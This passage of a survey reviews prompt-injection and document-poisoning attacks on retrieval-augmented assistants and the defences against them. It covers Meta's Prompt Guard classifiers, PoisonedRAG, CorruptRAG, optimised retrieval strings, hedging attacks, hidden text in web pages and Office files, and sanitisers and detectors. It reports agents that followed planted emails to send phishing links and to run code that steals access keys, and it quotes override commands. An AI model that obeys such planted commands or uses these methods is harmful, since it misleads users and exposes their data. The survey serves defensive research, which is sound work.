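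Meta recommended that developers block a user's message only if the classifier labelled it a jailbreak, but block third-party text if it was labelled either a jailbreak or an injection. Developers usually want to give users freedom in how they phrase requests, so a broad filter would get in the way. Meta didn't expect retrieved text to contain anything that looked like a prompt. It also considered third-party text the greater risk, because an injection there can harm the user.

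Meta tested the classifier on five sets of texts.

| Test set | Attacks detected | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same datasets as the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections from the same datasets as the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks from a separate English dataset | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| The separate dataset, machine-translated into several languages | 91.5% | 5.3% |
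| Indirect injections from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests | 71.4% | 1.0% |

The first two results are for familiar material, and Meta warns that they don't reflect performance on new uses. The last result is the most relevant to retrieved text. Meta tested the classifier on difficult examples of planted instructions and similar documents without them, and counted either label as a detection. The classifier missed more than a quarter of the attacks. If an attacker planted five such texts and the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.714^5, or about 81%. The gap between 97.5% and 71.4% may partly reflect Meta's choice of difficult examples, not only the channel.

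Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* introduced the second version of Prompt Guard in 2025, along with a smaller model of 22 million parameters. Both models use only two labels, benign and malicious. A text counts as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it would do any harm. Meta dropped the injection label because it had found in practice that the aim of detecting injections was "too broad to be useful". It gave no error rates from practice to support this, so outsiders can't judge how badly the label performed.

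For direct jailbreaks, Meta compared the versions on a private benchmark, using texts from datasets that it had not used in training. It set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. The larger new model caught 97.5% of the attacks and the smaller one 88.7%, while version 1 caught 21.2%.

The result for version 1 is surprising because its AUC on the English part of the benchmark was high, at 0.987, against 0.998 for the larger new model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so it hardly changes if slightly more than 1% of harmless texts score higher than most attacks. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging most of those harmless texts will then miss most of the attacks too. The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate is therefore more useful to a company that can tolerate only a few false alarms.

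Meta also tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools that may return text with planted instructions. This setup is closer to the retrieval channel. At settings that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, the larger new model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the smaller one 78.4%. Version 1 prevented 67.6%, and the best of three competing detectors 22.2%.

The new detector therefore did better on third-party text, even without a label designed for such text. That supports Meta's decision, but the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect, because Meta also expanded the training data, added a penalty for mistakes on harmless text and changed how the classifier splits text into tokens. The result also depends on how many of the benchmark's attacks openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, since version 2 is designed to detect those attacks.

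The case for version 1 is that users and documents have different rights to give instructions, so they should face different rules. Version 2, by its own definition, should pass the web page that asks a model to recommend one product above all others, because the request doesn't override anything. Someone planting a help-desk ticket could do the same by politely adding that refunds are quickest through a certain site.

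The version 1 classifier has to judge whether a command is out of place without knowing the user's question or the document's source, which is difficult. Manuals and help articles contain text that resembles prompts, contrary to what Meta expects of documents. Meta's 1.0% false positive rate came from one set of documents, and the rate could be higher for a store full of procedures.

A classifier can more often recognise version 2's target from wording alone. Few help articles tell the reader to disregard all previous instructions, so a detector for that language can run on both channels without many false alarms, and developers are more likely to leave it on. They could also set a lower threshold for chunks than for messages, which would make the detector more sensitive to attempts to override instructions, but it still wouldn't detect planted commands in general.

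On this evidence, version 2 is the better lightweight filter, at least for common attacks. The injection label was meant to catch instructions that would be acceptable from the user but not in a document. Version 2 leaves that problem unsolved, so a company using it needs some other protection against such instructions. Meta recommends other layers of defence and warns that attackers can design texts to evade either version.

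### Why documents often go unchecked

The vendors give some of their reasons for screening one channel more than the other. In its tagging example, AWS assumes that the company's own store is safe. Microsoft suggests in its guide that developers who get too many false alarms consider exempting trusted sources from the document shield. This is reasonable for a store that only a few employees can edit, but wrong for the help desk, whose store includes customers' tickets and public web pages. AWS warns that a company that crawls a public website may take in malicious content. The guardrail doesn't distinguish between the two situations, because it skips whatever the developer leaves unmarked.

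AWS also lists cost and speed as benefits of checking only part of a prompt, and it charges for guardrails by the amount of text they process. The customer's question about his March payment is 14 words long, and ten chunks of 100 words each would add about seventy times as much text. On the hardware Meta used, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model took 92.4 milliseconds to check up to 512 tokens, so checking ten chunks one after another would take about 0.9 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds with the smaller model. Checking the chunks in parallel shortens the wait but needs more computing power at once.

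A company can check a help article once, when it enters the store, and reuse the result for every question, so cost doesn't fully explain the gap. The company would have to repeat the check whenever the article changed or the detector improved, but for a stable collection this would still cost much less than checking every chunk for every question. This approach doesn't work for pages that the assistant fetches live.

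The evidence on false alarms is more mixed. AWS documents them as a reason to exclude the developer's instructions from screening, and Microsoft as a reason to exempt some documents. Meta's remark that the injection label is too broad suggests a similar problem. Fear of false alarms may also have led AWS to leave retrieved passages unscreened in Knowledge Bases, or made retrieval rails less common among NVIDIA's users, but neither company gives that reason.

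Products first built to stop users from misbehaving may have kept that purpose in their definitions and defaults. This explanation is also partly an inference, and none of the vendors gives it as the reason for its defaults. Microsoft released its jailbreak detector about four months before it announced the one for documents, although Greshake and colleagues had described indirect injection in February 2023. AWS reports that customers tend to focus most on direct injection, and its definition of a prompt attack fits this explanation.

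A platform also can't reliably tell where a document begins when an application sends one long prompt, so both Bedrock and Azure ask developers to mark the text. This difficulty can't explain what is screened in Knowledge Bases, where AWS's own service fetches the passages.

The company that builds the application is responsible for closing the gap. AWS's *Prompt injection security* states that preventing prompt injection is the customer's job, just as it is the customer's job to prevent SQL injection in an application that uses an Amazon database. Its first recommendation is to validate and sanitise all user input. It also recommends parameterised queries, which protect a database behind the assistant but, as David C explained, have no equivalent inside a language model. The help desk's developer could follow both recommendations and still not check tickets before the model reads them.

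## Experiments that attack through the document store

Researchers have measured the effect of unscreened planted documents by adding texts to copies of public document collections. Early attacks had very high success rates, but later experiments showed that these rates depended heavily on the attacker's texts outnumbering the genuine ones.

### Two conditions for a poisoned document

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe an attacker who picks a target question q* and a wrong answer a*, then writes a text p to produce that answer. As in the earlier definition of poisoning, the system must retrieve p for q*. They call this the retrieval condition. Their second, the generation condition, is

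G(q*, {p}) = a*,

which means that the model gives the wrong answer when p is the only chunk it reads. A real prompt contains other chunks too, but Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, so the attack builds each text from two parts. The first part is the target question itself. The second is a passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer. GPT-4 writes this passage, and tries again if a model that reads only the passage doesn't give that answer. This took fewer than three tries on average. The attacker needs no access to the retriever, the model or the other documents. At the help desk, the result might be a ticket that opens with "How do I get back a payment you took twice?" and then describes a 24-hour deadline.

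In the best-known experiment, Zou and colleagues attacked a system that searched the Natural Questions collection of 2,681,468 passages. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question to support it. The system retrieved five passages for each question and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. It gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attack also succeeded on 99% of questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage, and 91% from MS-MARCO, a collection of web passages.

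The model receives only the five chunks retrieved from the store, and on average 4.8 of them were the attacker's, even though the attacker planted just five texts among 2.7 million. The attack success rate fell when the attacker planted fewer than five texts or the system retrieved more than five chunks, because genuine passages then took up more of the prompt.

Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one condition well, again planting five per question.

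| Planted text (Natural Questions) | Planted share of the retrieved chunks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A string optimised to force the answer, unrelated to the question | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the wrong answer to this question | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The first two rows show that neither condition is enough alone. The false passage still works fairly well without the question in front of it because it is already on topic.

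### One planted text instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined 50 Natural Questions queries and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant, so five planted texts outnumber them. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini was 69%, even though the system retrieved the text for 99% of questions.

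The CorruptRAG attack uses a text that begins with the question, followed by claims that the correct answer is outdated and that recent data support the attacker's answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites these claims as an ordinary-looking passage. With one text per question, the two versions had success rates of 97% and 95% with GPT-4o-mini, and 89% and 85% with the larger GPT-4o.

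The system retrieved CorruptRAG's texts for 98% of questions, slightly less often than PoisonedRAG's, so CorruptRAG's higher ASR came from the generation condition. If the wrong answer appears only when the system has retrieved the planted text, dividing the ASR by the retrieval rate gives the chance that a retrieved text produces the wrong answer. For GPT-4o-mini, that chance rises from about 70% with PoisonedRAG to about 99% with CorruptRAG's first version. Retrieving up to 30 chunks instead of five made little difference.

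CorruptRAG works because one chunk in a prompt can comment on the others. Genuine documents do this too. A help article may explain that the refund period changed in March and that older tickets give the old one, and an assistant that ignored such statements would give customers outdated answers. The attacker must know the correct answer to discredit it, but can usually get it by asking the assistant.

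### Stores that already hold many correct passages

The collections in these tests contain few passages that answer any given question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), runs 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets and on two expanded versions of each, which contain extra passages that support the correct answer. Zhang is also the first author of the CorruptRAG paper.

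The table compares the original Natural Questions store with its medium expansion. The retrieval score is F1, which combines the share of retrieved chunks that are planted with the share of planted texts that the system retrieves. The score can approach 1 only if the attacker plants about as many texts per question as the system retrieves.

| Attack | ASR, original store | ASR, expanded store | Retrieval score, original | Retrieval score, expanded |
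|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown to the attacker | 62% | 11% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Planted command, retriever known | 97% | 14% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 89% | 14% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Planted command to refuse an answer | 85% | 3% | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The extra passages weakened both steps. CorruptRAG's first version almost disappeared from the search results. PoisonedRAG kept half of its retrieval score but lost more than four-fifths of its ASR, because the texts that still reached the model now competed with correct ones. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG had a slightly lower retrieval score than PoisonedRAG but more than four times its ASR. Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that CorruptRAG's first version stays effective on expanded stores, but these figures suggest that the rewritten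 version is the one that does. The medium expansion of HotpotQA gives a similar result, with 10% for the first version and 47% for the rewritten one.

PoisonedRAG's 62% on the original store is also well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, although the retrieval scores are the same. Differences in how answers were judged may account for part of the gap. The benchmark has GPT-4o-mini judge each answer, while Zou and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's wording as a success.

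Correct passages therefore give some protection, but less on subjects that few documents cover. The help desk may have dozens of closed tickets about double payments but only one article about refunds to a bank account that has since closed. An attacker who can choose the question will do better asking about those refunds. The rewritten CorruptRAG text still changed half of the answers in a store designed to resist it.

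### Getting a planted command retrieved

Many experiments on indirect prompt injection skip retrieval. For example, the user asks the assistant to act on the latest email, which the attacker sent. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a planted command would reach the model when a user asked an ordinary question. They used 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each, and planted one text per question. The command was to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". By itself, the command never appeared in the top five results.

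They then put a short string of tokens in front of the command and searched for the string x that maximised

f(x) = sim( E(q), E(x ‖ d) ),

where q is the question, d the command, E the embedding model, sim the similarity of two vectors, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The search begins with random strings and scores each one with the embedding model. It keeps the best fifth, makes the tokens in them more likely in the next batch, and repeats. This takes at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost about 21 cents per question with OpenAI's. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model or know what else is in the store.

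Strings of ten tokens or fewer were enough to make the system retrieve the planted text for nearly every question on seven of the collections. MS-MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, were harder to attack, and strings of about 15 tokens typically brought the retrieval rate above 80%. The similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document made a visible difference, but the size of the collection did not. On MS-MARCO this similarity averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed. The benchmark's expanded stores also make the attack harder by adding passages close to the question.

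The finding that an unaided command is never retrieved is narrow, because the command in that test had nothing to do with the questions. A ticket about double payments with a command in the middle would start much closer to the customer's query. In later tests on email, Chang and colleagues found that copying the user's question in front of the command got it retrieved every time for most of the attacks they tried. The retrieval step is therefore better at stopping a careless attacker than one who can guess what people will ask.

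An optimised string tuned on one embedding model may fail on another. Strings built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. The tests also left out rerankers and hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching. Either might rank the planted text lower.

Once the system had retrieved the "Yes" command, most of the 11 open language models followed it on nearly every collection. The models included versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna, and those trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable.

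Chang and colleagues also tested agents that could search a mailbox, send email and run code. The mailbox came from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the company's emails. For each of ten common questions, they planted one email that contained the optimised string, a copy of the question and a command. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Goal of the planted email | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
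|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that steals the user's access keys, with one agent | 2% | 22% |
| The same theft, with several cooperating agents | 80% | 36% |

The system retrieved the email at least 98% of the time in each of these tests, so nearly all the variation comes from what the agent did after reading it. GPT-4o usually refused to run the malicious code when it worked alone. Chang and colleagues suggest that the group ran the code because the agent that ran code received it from a teammate and never saw the email. Ten questions about one mailbox are too few to give precise rates, but the gap between 2% and 80% is too wide for chance to explain.

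### Commands compared with false facts

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG plant false statements and test planted commands only for comparison. Chang and colleagues mostly plant commands, with one smaller test of false statements. The benchmark covers both kinds.

When the attacker's texts fill the retrieved results, it matters little whether they are commands or false passages. On HotpotQA, where nearly everything the system retrieved was planted, Zou and colleagues measured success rates of 93% for commands and 99% for false passages. The difference is larger with only one planted text. In the CorruptRAG experiments on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, a command succeeded for 85% of questions and an ordinary false passage for 69%, even though the system retrieved the command less often. Genuine chunks can outweigh an ordinary false statement, but a command can tell the model to ignore them,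 and CorruptRAG gets a similar effect by declaring them outdated.

A language-model detector in the same study caught nearly all of the planted commands but few of the CorruptRAG texts, which contain no explicit command. A system's test results on planted commands are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle planted claims.

### Answers that avoid the question

An attacker may only want to make the assistant useless. Earlier "jamming" attacks planted documents that caused a system to refuse, and a sudden run of refusals is easy to notice. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, study what they call soft failures, in which the answer is fluent and on topic but avoids any definite conclusion by citing conflicts or doubts that the attacker made up.

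A ticket planted at the help desk might claim that departments give different refund times and that the policy is under review. The assistant would then tell the customer that timing depends on several factors. The customer wouldn't learn about the five-working-day rule, and would probably assume that the company never wrote one down.

The DEJA attack plants one document per question. The document begins with the question, continues with a passage that uses related vocabulary and introduces the supposed uncertainty, and ends with text meant to make the model hedge. A language model scores each answer on whether it solves the problem, contains specific facts and gives new information. An evolutionary search then revises the final part of the document, keeping the drafts whose answers score closest to a chosen low level of usefulness. The search penalises drafts that lead to overly informative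 answers or outright refusals.

On Natural Questions, DEJA caused soft failures for 92% of questions with Llama-2-7B and 82% with Mistral-7B, and refusals for 1% or fewer. On HotpotQA, soft failures ranged from 80% to 82% across three models, and refusals from 4% to 14%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the linking passage in a HotpotQA test, refusals rose from 13% to 24%, which they attribute to the abrupt change of subject. Retrieving up to ten chunks on Natural Questions didn't weaken the attack.

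These percentages depend on the usefulness score, which DEJA's search also optimises. This gives DEJA an advantage over the older attacks, which were designed for other goals. Zhang and colleagues checked the score against the judgements of four graduate students and against other scoring models, so DEJA probably does produce vague answers, though the size of its lead is uncertain.

Soft failures are difficult to prevent by changing the model because hedging is often correct. If two genuine help articles disagree about refund times, a careful assistant should mention it. DEJA fabricates such disagreements, and a model without information about where its documents came from can't reliably detect the fabrication.

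### Attacks that use both channels

The attacker in PoisonedRAG has to anticipate the user's question. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by altering the question as well as the document store. The attacker plants passages that support a wrong answer to a question he chooses, such as who directed a certain film. He also controls a component between the user and the system, such as a browser plugin or a proxy server, and uses it to add a suffix to every message. The suffix is an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and answer the attacker's question instead.

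The suffix gives the model a new instruction and also moves the query's vector towards the planted passages, so the retriever finds them whatever the user asked. With five planted passages and five retrieved chunks, the attack made seven of eight models give the attacker's answer every time on Natural Questions, and the eighth did so 96% of the time. PoisonedRAG's success rates on the same models ranged from 80% to 100%.

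Wang and colleagues also tested the suffix without any planted passages. They used a looser criterion for success, which counted any answer containing the wrong answer or a keyword from the attacker's question. On Natural Questions, the suffix had no effect on three models with retrieval turned off, but its success rates were 2%, 68% and 90% with retrieval from a clean store. For two of the models, the altered message therefore worked largely by changing which documents the system retrieved.

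The comparison with PoisonedRAG makes the new attack look stronger than it is. PoisonedRAG's score covers many target questions, while Wang and colleagues used one fixed question and wrong answer per dataset. Their near-perfect score therefore shows that the attack works for many users' messages, but not that it works for many targets. The new attack's answers may also be unrelated to what the user asked, which makes them easier to notice. A customer who asks about a payment and receives the name of a film director will know that something is wrong. An attacker who can rewrite messages in transit might also be able to rewrite the answers, which would make the planted passages unnecessary.

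The suffix reaches the system as part of the user's message, though the user didn't write it. Because it contains an explicit command to disregard the model's instructions, a detector on the user channel has a reasonable chance of catching it, but one that screens only documents would miss it.

The channels can also combine over time. A help desk that files each finished chat as a closed ticket turns one customer's messages into chunks for the next. An agent that saves records of past tasks can do the same with its users' requests. In a memory injection attack, someone sends the system messages that look ordinary, gets it to save a record containing a false claim or a harmful step, and waits for another user's question to retrieve that record. He doesn't need permission to edit the store. The chance of success has one more factor than before:

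P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(wanted answer | retrieved).

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and the other attacks in this section write directly to the store, so their results don't measure how likely a sentence planted in a conversation is to get there. That likelihood depends on how the system keeps its records. A short summary of each conversation may drop the planted sentence, while a word-for-word transcript preserves it. If every user has a separate memory, the planted sentence mostly affects the attacker's own conversations.

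Memory injection also complicates the screening of messages. A customer who writes "I thought refunds had to be requested within 24 hours" has made a harmless mistake that the assistant can correct. If the system later retrieves that sentence without the correction, the mistake can mislead someone else. A check on the incoming message is unlikely to flag it, so the system needs a second check when it saves the conversation.

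### Where laboratory tests differ from a help desk

The experimenters put their texts directly into a store that nobody edits. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and their attack reached a 95% success rate on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia containing 21 million passages. But they added the texts to the copy themselves, so the test doesn't show whether an editor would have reverted the changes before a RAG system collected them. An employee closing a support ticket might likewise notice that it states a deadline the company doesn't have.

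Most of these attackers also know the target question word for word. Rewording the questions lowered PoisonedRAG's ASR only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, but a real system may change more than the wording. When Zou and colleagues gave the questions to an agent that wrote its own searches, the ASR was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, attacks were also less effective in conversations with several turns and in systems that decide for each question whether to retrieve anything.

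Short factual questions make scoring easy. Zou and colleagues count a success if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. When they checked the answers by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, while the rate against PaLM 2 rose by one point. Scoring would be harder at a help desk, where an answer may contain several steps. If the assistant gives the correct refund procedure but adds a false deadline, a test designed for one-line answers can't measure the damage. The tests also don't measure whether a reader would believe the answer. GPT-4 generated the wrong answers, which only had to differ from the right ones, while a real attacker would choose one that customers had no reason to doubt.

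The age of the models also limits these results. Many of the headline figures come from PaLM 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and the newest models tested, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, date from 2025. Later models may be better at ignoring commands in documents. It is less clear that they would be better at rejecting a plausible false deadline, because the planted ticket may contain nothing to show that the deadline is wrong.

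## Experiments with cleaning and screening text

A RAG system has two chances to stop a planted document before the model reads it: when the ingestion program copies the document into the store, and when the retriever returns one of its chunks. The system has only one chance to check a user's message, and the check has to leave the request intact. Researchers have tested cleaning and screening mostly on documents. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker hid the text and whether it contains a command or only a false statement.

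### Removing text that readers can't see

An employee may notice a planted command if it is visible, so attackers often hide it. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists common ways to do this in web pages and PDF files. The text can match the background colour, sit outside the page, be fully transparent, or be marked as hidden. Text extraction still copies it into the store. Web pages also contain text that most visitors never see, such as alt text, which describes images for blind people, and ARIA labels, which describe buttons and menus for screen-reading software.

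Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested two kinds of cleaning on 6,200 social-media-style pages. HTML sanitisation removes hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes but keeps the visible text. Unicode normalisation replaces variant characters with standard ones and strips zero-width characters, which take up no space. An attacker can scatter zero-width characters through a command so that a keyword filter misses it.

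The prompt included an instruction not to follow any commands in the retrieved text. The table shows how often the model still followed the planted command.

| Where the command was | No cleaning | HTML sanitisation | Unicode normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
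| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% |

Each kind of cleaning worked on the hiding places it was designed for and almost nowhere else. Neither helped with ARIA labels, perhaps because the sanitiser treats them as harmless. The better results in each row average about 10%. When Guo and Wei combined both kinds of cleaning with attribution-gated answering, which makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, the average fell to 4.7%. Much of the drop from 10% to 4.7% may therefore come from the citation requirement.

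Cleaning reduced performance only slightly. On harmless pages, the two steps together lowered the retriever's ranking score from 0.462 to 0.450, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. HTML sanitisation added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and cut the attack success rate from 22.7% to 12.0% on 2,350 pages from real blogs, product documentation and forums.

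Guo and Wei also examined the attacks that still succeeded after cleaning. In 49% of them, the command was in the visible text of the page, so there was nothing hidden to remove. Another 31% used zero-width or look-alike characters inside blocks of computer code, which normalisation can miss. In the remaining 20%, the user's own question resembled the planted task.

### Checking that the extracted text matches the page

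Removing hidden text is enough only if the visible text reaches the model unchanged. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies PDF files in which the page a person inspects differs from the text a program extracts, even though the file may contain no hidden text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) mentions one way to produce this difference, a manipulated font that displays one character where the file stores another. An attacker could use such a font to show a 90-day deadline to the employee who approves a refund notice while giving the model a one-day deadline.

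Hidden text in Office files can also pass through extraction. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a Word report that has a false claim about a security certification in text marked as hidden. Two extraction tools, markitdown and python-docx, output the claim as ordinary report text.

Extraction can also lose visible text. In the same study, a manual gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi in its footer. An extractor that reads only the main body drops the footer, so the model summarises the manual without the limit. This can happen without an attacker, and no later check on the chunk can restore the missing figure.

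*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) finds that stripping invisible text misses most of the ways an Office file can mislead a model. In most of them, the file contains both the value displayed to the reader and a different value, and the extractor passes on only the second. Several popular RAG tools, including Haystack, RAGFlow and R2R, use python-docx for Word files by default, so one gap in that library can affect many products.

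Rejecting every file that contains a suspicious construction would also block ordinary documents. In samples of Office files, five of these constructions, including hidden columns, image descriptions and labelled links, each appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of files. Comparing the extracted text with the page as displayed, and sending only the mismatches to a person, is more precise. *PhantomLint* proposes a detector of this kind for web pages and PDFs. AWS suggests turning pages into images and reading the text back, which avoids the comparison but loses alt text and can misread characters. None of these methods stops false statements in visible text.

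### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

After retrieval, the system can check the wording of each chunk. One approach uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The filter drops chunks whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, on the theory that planted texts read less naturally than genuine ones.

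Zhang and colleagues benchmarked 13 poisoning attacks and found that the filter gave almost no benefit on Natural Questions. With the filter on, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 60%, planted commands stayed at 94%, and the first version of CorruptRAG rose from 89% to 90%. A language model writes PoisonedRAG's false passages, so it isn't surprising that another language model rates them as natural. The filter also failed against JamOpt, which optimises its text to make the system refuse. JamOpt's success rate rose from 59% to 63%.

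In paraphrasing, a language model rewords the user's message before retrieval, so that a document built around the original wording may rank lower. In Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG experiments, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 92% to 74% on MS-MARCO. The system retrieved noticeably fewer of the planted texts on MS-MARCO, which probably explains the larger drop.

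Paraphrasing had mixed results in the benchmark. It reduced the success rate of AgentPoison, an attack that responds to trigger words, from 99% to 48%. But it increased the success rate of the first version of CorruptRAG from 89% to 96%, and that of Phantom, another trigger-based attack, from 0% to 30%. Paraphrasing is hard to recommend on its own because it can make some attacks more effective.

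Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study tested whether paraphrasing a message would disable any direct injection in it. The study found that this gave partial protection, and the injection can also work on the model that does the paraphrasing.

### Detectors that look for instructions

The CorruptRAG experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the language-model detector, to judge whether each retrieved chunk contained explicit instructions. The system dropped the flagged chunks and answered from the rest. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with one planted text per question.

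| Planted text | Share flagged | ASR without the detector | ASR with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to give the wrong answer | 95% | 85% | 6% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 10% | 97% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 10% | 95% | 92% |

On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, the detector flagged none of the CorruptRAG texts, which contain no explicit command. It is unclear how often the detector wrongly flags genuine chunks. It passed 99% of them in the test with planted commands but only 80% in the tests with CorruptRAG, although the genuine chunks should have been nearly the same. The study doesn't explain the difference.

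A detector that also reads the user's question might do better, because it can judge whether an instruction belongs in the answer. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents nokast-secureRAG, a small model with about half a billion parameters that labels each pair of question and retrieved text as safe, suspicious or malicious. A larger model generated the examples, and a second one labelled them independently. Rai trained the detector only on examples where the two agreed.

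Rai compared it with a set of keyword rules and three public classifiers, all of which received only the retrieved text. The last column comes from a separate test of 120 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same sentence, word for word, but it is legitimate documentation in one and an attack on the assistant in the other.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Both texts in a pair labelled correctly |
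|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety classifier | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt Guard flagged 69.0% of Rai's harmless texts, which include how-to guides and other documentation. That rate is far above the 1.0% that Meta measured on its own set of documents, and it fits Meta's later remark that the injection label was too broad to be useful.

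Rai treats the last column as the most direct evidence that a detector needs to see the question. But the text around the shared sentence also differs, so a detector that never sees the question can still tell the two texts in a pair apart, as ProtectAI's did in more than half the pairs. Most of the attacks in the main test set were recognisable from the document alone. When Rai hid the question, nokast-secureRAG still flagged 98.7% of them, and its false positive rate rose only from 2.6% to 3.8%.

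The detector also had an advantage, because one model wrote both its training and its test examples. Rai also tested it on outside material, 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG. It flagged 0.7% of them, compared with 14.3% for the same small model before training. Training it to recognise commands seems to have made it worse at detecting false statements, though it was already poor at that. Rai accepts that a system would need a separate check on facts.

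### Deleting the instruction and keeping the rest

Dropping a whole chunk because of one planted sentence also discards the useful text around it. A sanitiser is meant to delete only that sentence, so it needs a rule for which sentences to delete.

*VIGIL* (2026) cleans the descriptions of an agent's tools by prompting a model to delete every command, obligation, recommendation, prohibition, warning and error message. This is workable for tool descriptions because the agent mainly needs to know what each tool does and which inputs it takes. In the help article, the same rule would remove the advice to open a billing ticket, but the customer would still learn that refunds take five working days.

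Applying this rule to a user's message would remove the task itself. The sanitiser would delete all of "Cancel my subscription and email me the last invoice", because it consists entirely of instructions. Even a question is a request for the assistant to do something. Instructions in a document can be removed without losing the task, because they are at most part of the answer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that deleting every command would also remove the tasks from an email listing someone's work for the week. Their DataFilter is a small language model that receives the trusted prompt along with the untrusted text, and removes only commands that are malicious or unrelated to the task. If a customer asks how to recover a double payment, advice to open a ticket is relevant and should stay.

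The DataFilter experiments used three benchmarks and, on each, the most successful of several fixed attack methods. On average, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 1.0%. The experiments excluded attacks whose wording is optimised against the model. They also treated the whole prompt as trusted, so they don't cover attacks by the user.

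*CommandSans* (2025) removes instructions addressed to an AI system from a tool's output. It trains a classifier to label each token as part of such an instruction or not, then removes the tokens that are. In one training example, a letter asks the recipient to post some documents and pay money into the writer's account, then ends with a note telling the email assistant to forward the recipient's bank statements. The classifier learns to remove only the note. That is right for prompt injection, but if the letter is a scam, the request for payment stays in.

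According to *PARSE* (2026), CommandSans caused no significant loss of usefulness on five benchmarks. *PARSE* hypothesises that such a classifier could wrongly delete the formal language of contracts and financial documents, where "shall" is common. It notes that nobody is known to have tested CommandSans on planted texts written to look like ordinary professional prose.

*PromptArmor* (2025) uses an existing language model as the guard. Its main test was *AgentDojo* (2024), the agent benchmark that Meta used for Prompt Guard 2, which has 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals. Without a defence, 54.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6.8% when the older GPT-3.5 was the guard and none when GPT-4.1 was. PromptArmor did less well on the other benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' DataFilter experiments, where 5.9% of attacks succeeded on average and performance on ordinary tasks fell by 4.1%.

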